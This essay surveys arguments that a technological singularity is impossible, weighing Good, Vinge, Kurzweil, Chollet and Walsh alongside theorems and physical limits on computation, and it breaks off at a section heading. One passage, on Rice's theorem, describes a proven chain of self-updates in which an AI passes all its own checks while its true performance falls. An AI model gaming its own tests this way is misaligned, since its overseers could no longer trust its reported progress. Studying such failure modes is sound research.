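# Arguments that a technological singularity is impossible, and the record of past predictions of impossibility

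## The claim, and what it would mean for it to be impossible

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine-driven technical progress becomes so fast that nobody can forecast the future beyond it. The usual route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) makes the next come faster until AI far exceeds human ability. The idea has had critics for about as long as it has existed. Some argue that no machine could ever think well enough to start an intelligence explosion, while others argue only that research gets harder faster than machines get smarter. A common reply is that people have built many things that scientists had called impossible. Whether that reply works depends on exactly what people are predicting and what their critics mean by "impossible".

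### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The standard statement of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people would have designed the first one, it could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

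Most of this follows from the definition, but the word "unquestionably" does not. Building one better machine doesn't guarantee a run of better machines, and a run need not speed up. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, points to a premise that fills part of this gap, which the philosopher David Chalmers had named the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. If the thesis is true, Chalmers can show by induction that enough generations lead to superintelligence. If it is false, the run may level off well before anything dramatic happens. For example, a machine 10% cleverer might be only 1% better at designing its successor, and the gains might keep shrinking. The thesis also doesn't specify how long a generation takes.

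Good had been less sure a few years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that a machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a little more again. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. But he also wrote that machines might reach a level at which improvement must stop, and be merely "fantastically useful" for retrieving information, translating and producing uninspired music. He thought such a ceiling unlikely but did not claim to have ruled it out.

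Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, applied the word "singularity" to this kind of runaway. John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s for the general acceleration of technology. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, and insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essential part. He argued that minds greater than human ones would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater minds in even less time. He thought such minds could come from AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. Based on the steady trend in computer hardware, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

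Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. If the brain's computing power was vastly greater than most researchers assumed, or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds were correct, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Computers would be very powerful, but there would be no runaway growth in machine intelligence.

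The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil bases his argument on trends. His main evidence in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. When one technology reached its limits, another took over, and he counted the integrated circuit as the fifth such technology. He extended the pattern to technology as a whole, estimating that its rate of progress doubles every decade, which would multiply the pace about a thousandfold in a century. He calls the nearly vertical stretch of that curve the Singularity, and he states in *The Six Epochs* (2005) that growth there remains finite. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his dates as 2029 for an AI that can do everything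 a human being can and 2045 for the Singularity.

Kurzweil's law includes feedback, since better methods help to create still better ones and success draws in more money. It also includes minds that redesign themselves, but they appear late, as a result of the trend, whereas in Good's argument they cause the acceleration. The two versions therefore have different weak points. Refuting the proportionality thesis would not undermine Kurzweil's plot of computer prices, and Good's argument would survive if computers stopped getting cheaper, since a machine might still find better algorithms for the hardware it had.

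### Helping, taking over and speeding up

In its widest sense, recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work that produces better AI systems. People use the phrase for at least three different events: AI helping people build AI, AI building its successor with no people involved, and an accelerating process in which each round of improvement brings the next one sooner. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) uses the phrase for AI that builds its successor without human intervention, while Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, which covers the same study, uses it for the accelerating process.

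Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, distinguished weak recursion from strong recursion in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in November 2026. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. This is extremely common. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railroads carried the materials for laying further railroads. In strong recursion, a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened. He does not count humans as an exception because parents do not design their children's brains, even though each generation passes on more knowledge to the next.

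A study by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, prompted Ball's post. METR found that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been improving its models about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion here but almost none of strong recursion, because he suspects that people still specify most of the tasks. His employer has a stake in how the public interprets such findings, but his view fits METR's own caveat, reported by CNA, that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

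Whether self-improvement accelerates is a separate question from who does the work. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that self-improvement may become an intelligence explosion if its pace increases. Under strong recursion, an AI might build its successor entirely alone, take a year over it, and gain 10% each time. It would then improve at a steady compound rate, doubling about every seven years. Weak recursion, in which people stay in charge, could still accelerate if AI assistance made each new model arrive sooner than the last. A single jump to roughly double the previous speed, such as METR reported, is consistent with either a lasting acceleration or a one-off gain. To tell them apart, researchers would need to see the rate rise again and trace that rise to the better models.

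In the most extreme case, a quantity becomes infinite within a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives an exact condition for this in a process that runs in generations. Let Tₙ be the time that generation n takes and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. The process reaches a mathematical singularity if and only if the times Tₙ add up to a finite total while the gains ΔAₙ add up to infinity. If every generation takes the same time, no gains are large enough, because infinitely many generations never fit into a finite period. But small gains can be enough if the generations shorten fast enough. The paper's example has gains of 1/n and generation times of 1/n^1.01. Those times sum to about 100.6, so if the first generation took a year, the infinite series would be over in about a century.

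Nothing physical is likely to become infinite, but most people who predict a singularity do not claim that anything will. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, contrasts the function 1/(1−t), which approaches infinity as t approaches 1, with 2^t, which is finite at every date, and notes that many proponents claim only the second kind of growth. Good's explosion only has to reach a level far beyond human ability, which is still finite. An argument that it cannot happen has to show that progress would stop or slow down before reaching that level.

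### What "impossible" could mean

In the strongest sense, calling a singularity impossible means that a law of nature or a theorem rules it out, as with a perpetual motion machine. No amount of money or time would make it possible. To establish this, a critic needs a correct law or theorem and a correct demonstration that it applies to a singularity, and a single working example would refute the claim.

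A critic may instead mean that the event is possible in principle but, like underwater cities, blocked in practice. The obstacle could be cost, diminishing returns, or a bottleneck (an irreplaceable input that limits progress however much the other inputs grow). Examples include Vinge's scenario in which chip design becomes too complex to automate, and the worry that each advance in AI takes more research than the one before. These claims depend on measurable quantities that can change, so one that was true in 2016 may no longer be true in 2026.

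In its weakest sense, "impossible" means that the event will not happen by a given date. We can test such a claim, or the opposite prediction, by waiting. Good's ultraintelligent machine had not appeared by 1978 or by the end of the twentieth century, so he was wrong about the timing, but this does not settle whether he was wrong about the intelligence explosion.

Each of these claims entails the weaker ones below it but not the stronger ones above. If a theorem forbids something, it will not happen by 2045, but many things that will not happen by 2045 are possible. People still switch between these meanings. It also matters which event they are calling impossible. Nobody can still call it impossible for AI to help build AI, because that is already happening.

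The best-known critics of the intelligence explosion mostly make the more modest claims. Walsh, a computer scientist, gives several reasons why runaway growth is "improbable", some of them based on physical and mathematical limits. In the same article, he expects superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis depends on strong assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported. According to a summary by the economics writer Noah Smith on the blog Noahpinion, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that an explosion is not imminent.

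Arguments for the stronger claim come from people who argued against machine intelligence in general, such as the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, both of whom Vinge mentions. Penrose holds that human understanding achieves things that no computation can. Searle holds that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. If Penrose is right, Good's definition may describe a machine that no one could program. Even if Searle is right, a machine without a mind in his sense might still design better machines.

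### What a record of failed predictions can do

The reply that scientists have been wrong about impossibility before is an argument from a base rate, which is the share of comparable past cases that turned out a given way. For example, suppose a builder tells a homeowner that a wall in her kitchen cannot come out. She asks her neighbors and hears of ten times a builder said that something could not be done. In six of those cases another builder later did it, so her base rate for mistaken verdicts is six in ten.

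The ten cases are her reference class, the set of past cases that she treats as comparable. If she had counted only walls, or only this builder's verdicts, she might have got a different number. She also has a reason to distrust the six, because neighbours are more likely to talk about a builder who was wrong than about a wall that is still standing. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when some cases are more likely than others to be remembered and collected.

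How much the six in ten should sway her depends on what the builder offers as evidence. If he offers only his thirty years in the trade, he is asking her to take his word, and other builders' track record is about the best evidence she has of how reliable his word is. But if he lifts a ceiling panel and shows her a beam resting on the wall, other builders' mistakes have no bearing on whether the beam is there. To refute him, she would have to find a flaw in his argument, such as that the beam carries no load or that a steel post could replace the wall.

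The record still matters, because she may have misread what she saw. Suppose beams like this one sit above 95% of load-bearing walls and 5% of other walls. Before looking, she gave the builder a 40% chance of being right. After looking, the chance is (0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05), or about 93%. If she had started from 10%, she would have ended at about 68%. A bad record leaves more room for doubt, but good specific evidence can outweigh most of that doubt.

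The same goes for arguments against an intelligence explosion. When a critic relies on reputation, past failures by people of similar reputation are fair evidence against the critic. When the critic gives premises and reasoning, the conclusion can be wrong only if a premise is false or a step does not follow, and past predictions about other technologies, such as airships, can't show which. At most, history gives us a good reason to check confident arguments closely, because they often contain a mistake that nobody has spotted yet.

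A past prediction also has to match the strength of the claim it is used against. Kurzweil cites biochemists who, in 1990, had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could transcribe all of it within fifteen years. They were wrong about how long it would take. Their mistake is some evidence against confident claims that AI will not do something by 2045, but very little evidence against a theorem that it is impossible.

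Good had noticed the weakness of this kind of reasoning in his opponents by 1962. He wrote that most scientists had denied that intelligent machines were feasible by relying on "primitive scientific induction": no machine had ever thought, so none would. Arguing that the doubters must be wrong now because they were wrong before is a similar induction. Doubters can also argue this way, citing Good's own prediction of 1978 and the writer Charles Platt's observation, repeated by Vinge in 1993, that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years.

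## Arguments from mathematics and from the nature of intelligence

Several arguments against an intelligence explosion start from a theorem. Few people dispute the theorems, but there is disagreement about whether they apply to machines that design better machines. Other arguments start from a view of what intelligence is, and people also disagree about that view.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems show that, averaged over every possible problem, no method of solving problems does better than any other, including random guessing. Suppose, for example, that the task is to guess the next toss of a coin after seeing a thousand tosses, and that every possible sequence of tosses counts equally. Each sequence in which the next toss is heads has a counterpart with the same first thousand tosses in which the next is tails, so any rule for guessing is right in exactly half the cases.

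François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the neural-network software Keras, relied on this result in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. He reasoned that if no method is better than another overall, intelligence is always specific to particular problems, so a machine has no general intelligence that it could keep increasing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long argued that an intelligence explosion is possible, answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main point is that some sequences are more likely than others in our world. After a coin has landed M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of heads on the next flip as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two thirds. This rule can learn the bias of any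 coin, so it is more general than a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance. People are more general still, because they also notice repeating patterns that Laplace's rule misses. None of these methods beats chance over all possible sequences, but they all beat it in a world that contains biased coins and repeating patterns. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) similarly argues that real machine learning problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it.

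The argument would also rule out differences in ability that already exist. Averaged over all possible problems, a human does no better than an octopus, yet humans have walked on the Moon. The theorems support only the narrower point that any learner needs some built-in assumptions and some experience, and they don't specify how much of either.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that can do ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a program could list, cannot prove some true statements about numbers. He showed how to build, for any such system, a statement that amounts to "this system does not prove this statement". Because the system is consistent, it cannot prove the statement, so the statement is true.

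The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that minds are different from machines. He reasoned that a machine that proves theorems is a formal system, so there is a Gödel statement it cannot prove, but a human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true. Penrose later built his own case on the same idea. If they are right, nobody could build Good's ultraintelligent machine.

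The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that the statement is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent, which is very hard to know about a program as complicated as an AI. Her own reasoning may also have a Gödel statement that she can't recognise. The standard reply, as Yudkowsky notes, is to ask "Why doesn't your argument rule out humans?"

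Even if Lucas was right, a machine that cannot prove one odd statement about itself might still design a faster chip or a better training method. An intelligence explosion requires machines that are better than people at AI research, which is a weaker condition than Good's definition. Penrose's broader claim, that no computation can reproduce part of human understanding, would matter more, but only if AI research depends on that part.

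### Can a program recognise an improvement?

A self-improving system has to tell improvements from mistakes. Under Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every other program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Performs better than the current version" is generally a property that some programs have and others don't, so no program can decide it in every case.

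In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) considered an AI that proposes changes to itself and an automated gate that accepts or rejects them. They proved that no such gate can always reach a decision without ever accepting a change that is not an improvement or rejecting one that is.

Moser and colleagues' proof constructs a candidate program that the gate must misjudge. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and scores 0 otherwise, and the current version scores 0. The candidate runs the gate on its own code. If the gate accepts it, the candidate outputs 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, the candidate outputs 1 and is an improvement. A similar construction defeats a program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals. The result also holds if the gate uses randomness and may be wrong up to a third of the time. Moser and colleagues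 also wrote the main proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so the mathematics is unlikely to be wrong.

But a gate can be useful even if it rejects some good candidates. Suppose the gate runs each candidate for a million steps and accepts it only if it has output 1 by then. This gate never accepts a bad candidate, but it misses good ones that take longer, including the troublesome one, which can't finish running the gate within a million steps. The theorem would rule out an intelligence explosion only if such gates had to miss nearly every useful improvement, and nothing in the proof implies that. Software has improved even though human engineers have never had a perfect gate. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that Rice's theorem and a system's inability to certify its own future reasoning bound recursive self-improvement "without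 precluding its existence".

Another result from Moser and colleagues is more worrying in practice. A gate that uses a test of limited length on a limited list of proposals can guarantee improvement only in the test score. They construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score while true performance falls, so an AI could pass all its own checks while getting steadily worse. The construction shows that such chains exist but not how common they are, and developers can change a test that no longer measures what they care about.

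### Problems that grow faster than computers

Some problems can be solved in principle but require too much computation as they grow. In some of them, the work doubles with each added element, as when a program tries every combination of a row of on/off switches. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations, so every ten extra switches multiply the work by about a thousand. If a computer can handle 50 switches in a day, one a thousand times faster can handle only about 60, and one a million times faster only about 70. A computer that doubled in speed every year could handle just one more switch each year.

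Walsh counts this among the obstacles to runaway growth. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) adds that if certain hard problems have no fast exact method, as most computer scientists believe, machines will only be able to solve them approximately. Better solutions would then have to come from more hardware rather than more intelligence. Yampolskiy also points to problems with no room left for improvement. Researchers have completely solved checkers, for example, so no intelligence can improve on the best play they found.

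The arithmetic is right, but it applies to methods that must find an exact answer even in the hardest cases. Useful work rarely requires that. A delivery company can use a short route without proof that it is the shortest. Nobody has worked out perfect play in chess, yet programs easily beat the best human players. Walsh himself says that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, while much of AI consists of rules of thumb that work well in practice. He adds that these rules also have limits, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some problems.

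A better method can also slow the growth in computing time. If each added element increases the time by 10% instead of doubling it, a machine a thousand times faster can handle about 72 more elements instead of ten. To argue from complexity against an intelligence explosion, a critic would have to show that designing better AI requires exact solutions to problems whose computing time grows too fast. People have improved AI for decades without such solutions.

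### Learning from its own output

Another argument is that a closed program can't add information to itself. It rests on the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data can't increase the information it carries about its source. A photocopy of a photocopy, for example, has no more detail than the first copy. An AI that learns only from its own output therefore can't increase its knowledge of the outside world.

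Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, applied this to large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. In his model, each generation learns from a mixture of fresh data from the world and text that the previous generation produced. Without fresh data, rare things disappear. Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 words of a model's output. A sample of 1,000 words has about a 90% chance of missing it. If it does, a successor that fits the sample exactly will never use the word. Zenil initially concluded that if the share of fresh data falls towards zero, the system must degenerate, leading to an "implosion" rather than an explosion.

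That conclusion is too strong for the simplest version of his model, in which each generation copies its mixture perfectly. If a share α of the mixture is outside data, the gap between the model and the world is multiplied by 1 − α each round. If the share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, then after 99 rounds it is 1%, and the gap is 1% of its original size. The gap still shrinks towards zero as the share does, as long as the shares add up to infinity. Real training also adds new errors each round, and a dwindling supply of outside data may be too small to correct them.

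The scope of Zenil's argument depends on what counts as outside data. In a later, narrower version of the paper, he accepts that a system is not closed if it submits proofs to a proof checker, times its code on a trusted benchmark, runs experiments or plays a game with fixed rules. Such a system could be highly autonomous, with no people supplying data. He says his equations support claims about particular loops, not about every neural system.

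He also ran a toy test with 48 hidden rules, each generating a string of binary digits. A program saw the first eight digits and then updated its beliefs 14 times. When it treated its own guesses as new evidence, it predicted 53.8% of later digits correctly, barely better than chance. When each round revealed one true digit at random, it reached 99.0%, and when it could choose which digit to see, it reached 100%. In all three cases its beliefs perfectly fitted the evidence it had accepted, so checking them for consistency couldn't have revealed the failure.

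AI research is an open loop, because a system that trains a new model and measures its performance gets information from outside itself. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found a similar pattern. Self-training works in areas such as code and mathematics, where answers can be checked, and degrades where they can't. A model that trains only on its own output is therefore unlikely to produce an intelligence explosion. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that runs good experiments, but the experiments take time and computing power, and someone or something has to judge the results.

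### Chollet's argument from situation

The no-free-lunch theorem was a small part of Chollet's essay. Yudkowsky's reply gives the essay's title as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces its opening as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, a more cautious title that suits the argument better. Chollet's main premise is that intelligence is part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. On this view, improving the brain alone achieves little, just as speeding up one conveyor belt doesn't increase a factory's output. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made related arguments about computers decades earlier.

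Chollet's first evidence is about bodies and upbringing. He doubts that a human brain placed in an octopus would survive for more than a few days, and he notes that children who grow up in the wild never develop normal human abilities. Yudkowsky replies that people learn to drive cars and fly planes, though evolution never prepared them to. He adds that children have always grown up around other people, so evolution had no reason to produce brains that could develop without them, but engineers might still design a mind that can. He agrees that any mind needs some experience, but he says an AI might get enough in three days rather than three decades.

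Chollet also argues that if brains were the limiting factor, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world. But as Yudkowsky points out, all humans have nearly the same kind of brain. Einstein's was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would be a mistake to infer that humans can't reach the Moon. This reply seems logically right to me, since the range of intelligence within one species is weak evidence about what minds of other designs can do.

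Next, Chollet says that no individual could build a superhuman AI, that civilization will build it over a long period, and that the resulting AI will be no more able than any of us to design something greater than itself. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no human games and in three days of playing against itself surpassed everything people had learned about Go. He asks why designing AI should be different. One possible answer is that every game of Go ends in a clear result that takes very little time and computing power to obtain, while testing a new way to train an AI can take weeks and a lot of computing power. AlphaGo Zero refutes the general rule that one system can't outdo a civilization, but it is weaker evidence about AI research.

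Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree most directly about bottlenecks. Chollet claims that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but not to new physics or biology experiments, and suggests that progress might then be 50 times faster. That number is a guess, but if Chollet is right, progress would barely speed up at all. This is hard to believe, because AI researchers spend much of their day thinking and writing code.

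Finally, Chollet argues that self-improving systems are already common, but that they improve linearly or level off. His examples include armies, which conquer land that supports larger armies, and science, which produces tools for doing more science. Yudkowsky answers that world economic output has grown exponentially, although he broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear and blames bureaucracy. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains great influence. But he rejected the title of Chollet's essay and thought that science had been accelerating because people use its results to make more progress.

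Yudkowsky set out to show that Chollet's arguments fail to establish their conclusion, not to prove that an explosion will happen, and he mostly succeeds. One of Chollet's premises is now out of date. In 2017 Chollet could describe AI systems as specialists in extremely narrow tasks, such as playing Go or sorting images into categories, but a single language model can now write code, work on mathematics and translate literature. His claim about bottlenecks has held up better, because it depends on how much of AI research is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments.

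### Walsh's doubts

Walsh's "fast thinking dog" argument, adapted from an idea of Vinge's, is that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is a fair objection to the view that faster chips alone would produce an intelligence explosion. It is a weaker objection to Good's version, in which the machine can already design AI at least as well as people can, because speeding up a competent researcher is quite different from speeding up a dog. Walsh adds that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training. That is true, but once one program has been trained, others can copy what it learned.

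Walsh also sees no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point. It is one region on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and it is unclear whether a machine would have to surpass the average person or the cleverest person ever. Some proponents reply that humans are special because they can design new intelligence. Walsh says this assumes the conclusion, because we don't know that we are clever enough to build a machine that could start an intelligence explosion. He is right that matching human intelligence wouldn't guarantee one. But he accepts that some tipping point may exist, and an explosion could begin wherever machines become good enough at AI research, whether or not that level is related to ours.

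Walsh considers his "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest. He argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving your ability to do it. Yampolskiy's example of a program that makes other programs run faster illustrates the difference. If it were run on its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and after a few more rounds it would stop improving. It would do the same job faster, but it wouldn't have found a better way to do it. Walsh observed in 2016 that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but that people, not the networks, had improved the learning algorithms behind them.

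The distinction still holds, but AI research is a task, and developers can train machines to do it. Chen and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which have discovered algorithms used in the infrastructure of AI development. It is still unclear how much such systems contribute and whether their contributions compound. Walsh's separate argument from diminishing returns bears on the second question.

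Walsh's last argument is that intelligence may have limits. Some would come from physics, and others might emerge from complexity, much as brain size seems to limit human social groups to between 100 and 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think that people are close to such a limit, or that they are far below it. An intelligence explosion would require the limit to be far above human ability. People had played Go for thousands of years before AlphaGo Zero showed how much better it could be played, and nobody knows how much better than people a machine could be at AI research.

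## Physical limits and the supply of hardware

Computers are physical objects, so the laws of physics limit how much computing anyone can do with a given amount of energy, matter and time. Improvements cannot continue past those limits, but whether the limits rule out an intelligence explosion depends on how high they are. Limits just above the human brain's computing capacity would rule one out, but an explosion could begin and end without reaching limits a million times higher.

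### The energy needed to erase a bit

The best-known limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing information produces heat. Seth Lloyd explains why in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it held 0 or 1. At the level of individual particles, the laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the information about the old value can't disappear. Unless the computer stores that information elsewhere in its memory, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

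Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature (300 K), this is (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A one-watt lamp uses one joule per second, which at this minimum is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can, in principle, perform any calculation in reversible steps, which keep enough information to recover the earlier state. Such a computer could use less energy than Landauer's limit. Engineers have built small reversible circuits, but ordinary chips constantly erase information.

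For comparison, the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, uses 700 watts to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, enough to erase about 240 million bits at the minimum energy. How far the chip is from the limit depends on how many bits each operation has to erase. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a post on a discussion forum, estimates that multiplying two numbers requires erasing no more bits than the two numbers contain. At 32 bits for two 16-bit numbers, the H100 uses nearly 8 million times the minimum energy.

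Real circuits also erase intermediate results. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that a 16-bit multiplier might need around 4,800 transistors. If every one of them erased a bit in each operation, the H100 would still use about 50,000 times the minimum energy.

### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts (Wang, 2026, *How does the brain do more with less energy?*), enough for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second at Landauer's minimum energy per erasure. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who was studying how much computing power it would take to match the brain, asked the physicist David Wolpert whether this calculation could provide an upper limit. Wolpert warned that "we are basically clueless about how the brain's computation works" (Open Philanthropy, 2020, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*).

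Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, combined this method with others, such as estimating the computation needed to model the brain's cells. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does on 20 watts what an H100 does on 700, so it is about 35 times as efficient. But a 20-watt computer that erased 32 bits per operation at Landauer's minimum would be about 200,000 times as fast as the brain. If the figure is 10²¹, the brain is already more efficient than such a computer could be. However, a machine can use more than 20 watts. A million H100s would perform 10²¹ operations a second on 700 megawatts, which is less than the output of a large nuclear reactor. To match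 the brain, they would also need enough memory and the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create.

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) estimates that a machine three times as capable as one person would need about 10¹⁵ watts, roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States in 2022. The estimate is based on a detailed simulation of 10 million neurons in a mouse's cortex, which drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity. Stiefel and Coggan scaled this up to a human brain, corrected for the slow speed, and estimated that brains are 2.7 × 10¹³ times as energy-efficient as chips.

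Stiefel and Coggan's estimate assumes that a machine as intelligent as a brain must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of one. They reject the idea that clever programs could provide a shortcut, but pocket calculators do arithmetic and language models write working code without simulating neurons. They accept that superintelligence is possible in principle, perhaps with hardware that works more like living tissue.

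The forum post responded to a writer using the name jacob_cannel, who had claimed that the brain is already close to the thermodynamic limit on energy efficiency. He argued that handling a bit reliably takes about 50 times Landauer's minimum energy and that the wiring between components wastes even more. The post argued that a computer could, in principle, recover most of the energy it uses to store a bit, and that physics sets no minimum energy for moving one. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannel answered that he had meant conventional computers, which recover none of that energy, and that almost nobody was working on reversible ones.

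The brain may therefore be close to the best that conventional engineering can do, but it is probably far from the best that physics allows. This weakens the argument that the laws of physics make better machines impossible.

### How fast matter can compute

Other limits concern speed. In the 1960s the mathematician Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc² with quantum theory to propose a maximum rate of computing for a given mass. His limit was mc²/h, where h is Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram. Critics objected that he had misunderstood the uncertainty principle, among other things.

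Lloyd used a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A computer has to change from one distinguishable state to another to compute, and a quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to do so, where ħ is h/2π. A computer with that energy can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy, the maximum would be 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among more components doesn't help, because each one then runs proportionally more slowly.

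Nobody is likely to build such a machine. Its memory would look like a plasma at a billion degrees, and Lloyd calculates that removing its errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. He also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores a bit on each atomic nucleus, and puts its limit at about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, still 10²⁵ times as fast as an H100. But getting information in and out would be hard. At a trillion bits a second, reading 10²³ bits one after another would take thousands of years.

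The speed of light is a further limit. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of the H100's clock, and would need about 6,000 ticks to cross a data centre one kilometre wide. Computers can make up for some of this delay by doing many things at once. But if each step of a calculation depends on the result of the last, the steps must run in order, so adding distant chips won't make the calculation much faster.

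Growth in computing therefore has to end, perhaps sooner than a factor of 10²⁵ suggests. That factor is only about 83 doublings, so a kilogram of hardware that doubled in speed every year would reach Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter within a century. But growth may not end until hardware is far more powerful than the human brain.

### Where improvement could stop

Progress might stop well before these limits. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists several possible ceilings.

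The highest limit is on intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game stacked against it, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system such as the weather. The next limit is on intelligence per unit of resource. Even with the best possible hardware and algorithms, a civilization in our solar system would have only one star's energy to use, and spreading to other stars would be slow.

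Particular technologies impose lower limits. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the computer it runs on. Training data could also run short, since a lot of knowledge is hard to put into words. The process might stall even earlier because of a weakness in the AI that started it. Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could end at any of these levels, though people often assume it would continue up to the limits of intelligence itself.

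Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS chips, the kind in use today, from the least energy such chips could spend on switching transistors and charging the wires between them. Their central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, uncertain by roughly a factor of five in either direction. The estimate excludes reversible computing, optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory.

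The energy efficiency of graphics chips, the type used for AI, had been doubling about every 2.7 years. A 200-fold improvement takes fewer than eight doublings, so at that pace the H100's successors would reach the ceiling around 2043. They would reach it sooner if an intelligence explosion sped up chip design. On Carlsmith's central estimate, chips at the ceiling would be only about six times as efficient as the brain. After that, more computing would require more chips and more power, or a different kind of computer.

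### Chips, factories and power

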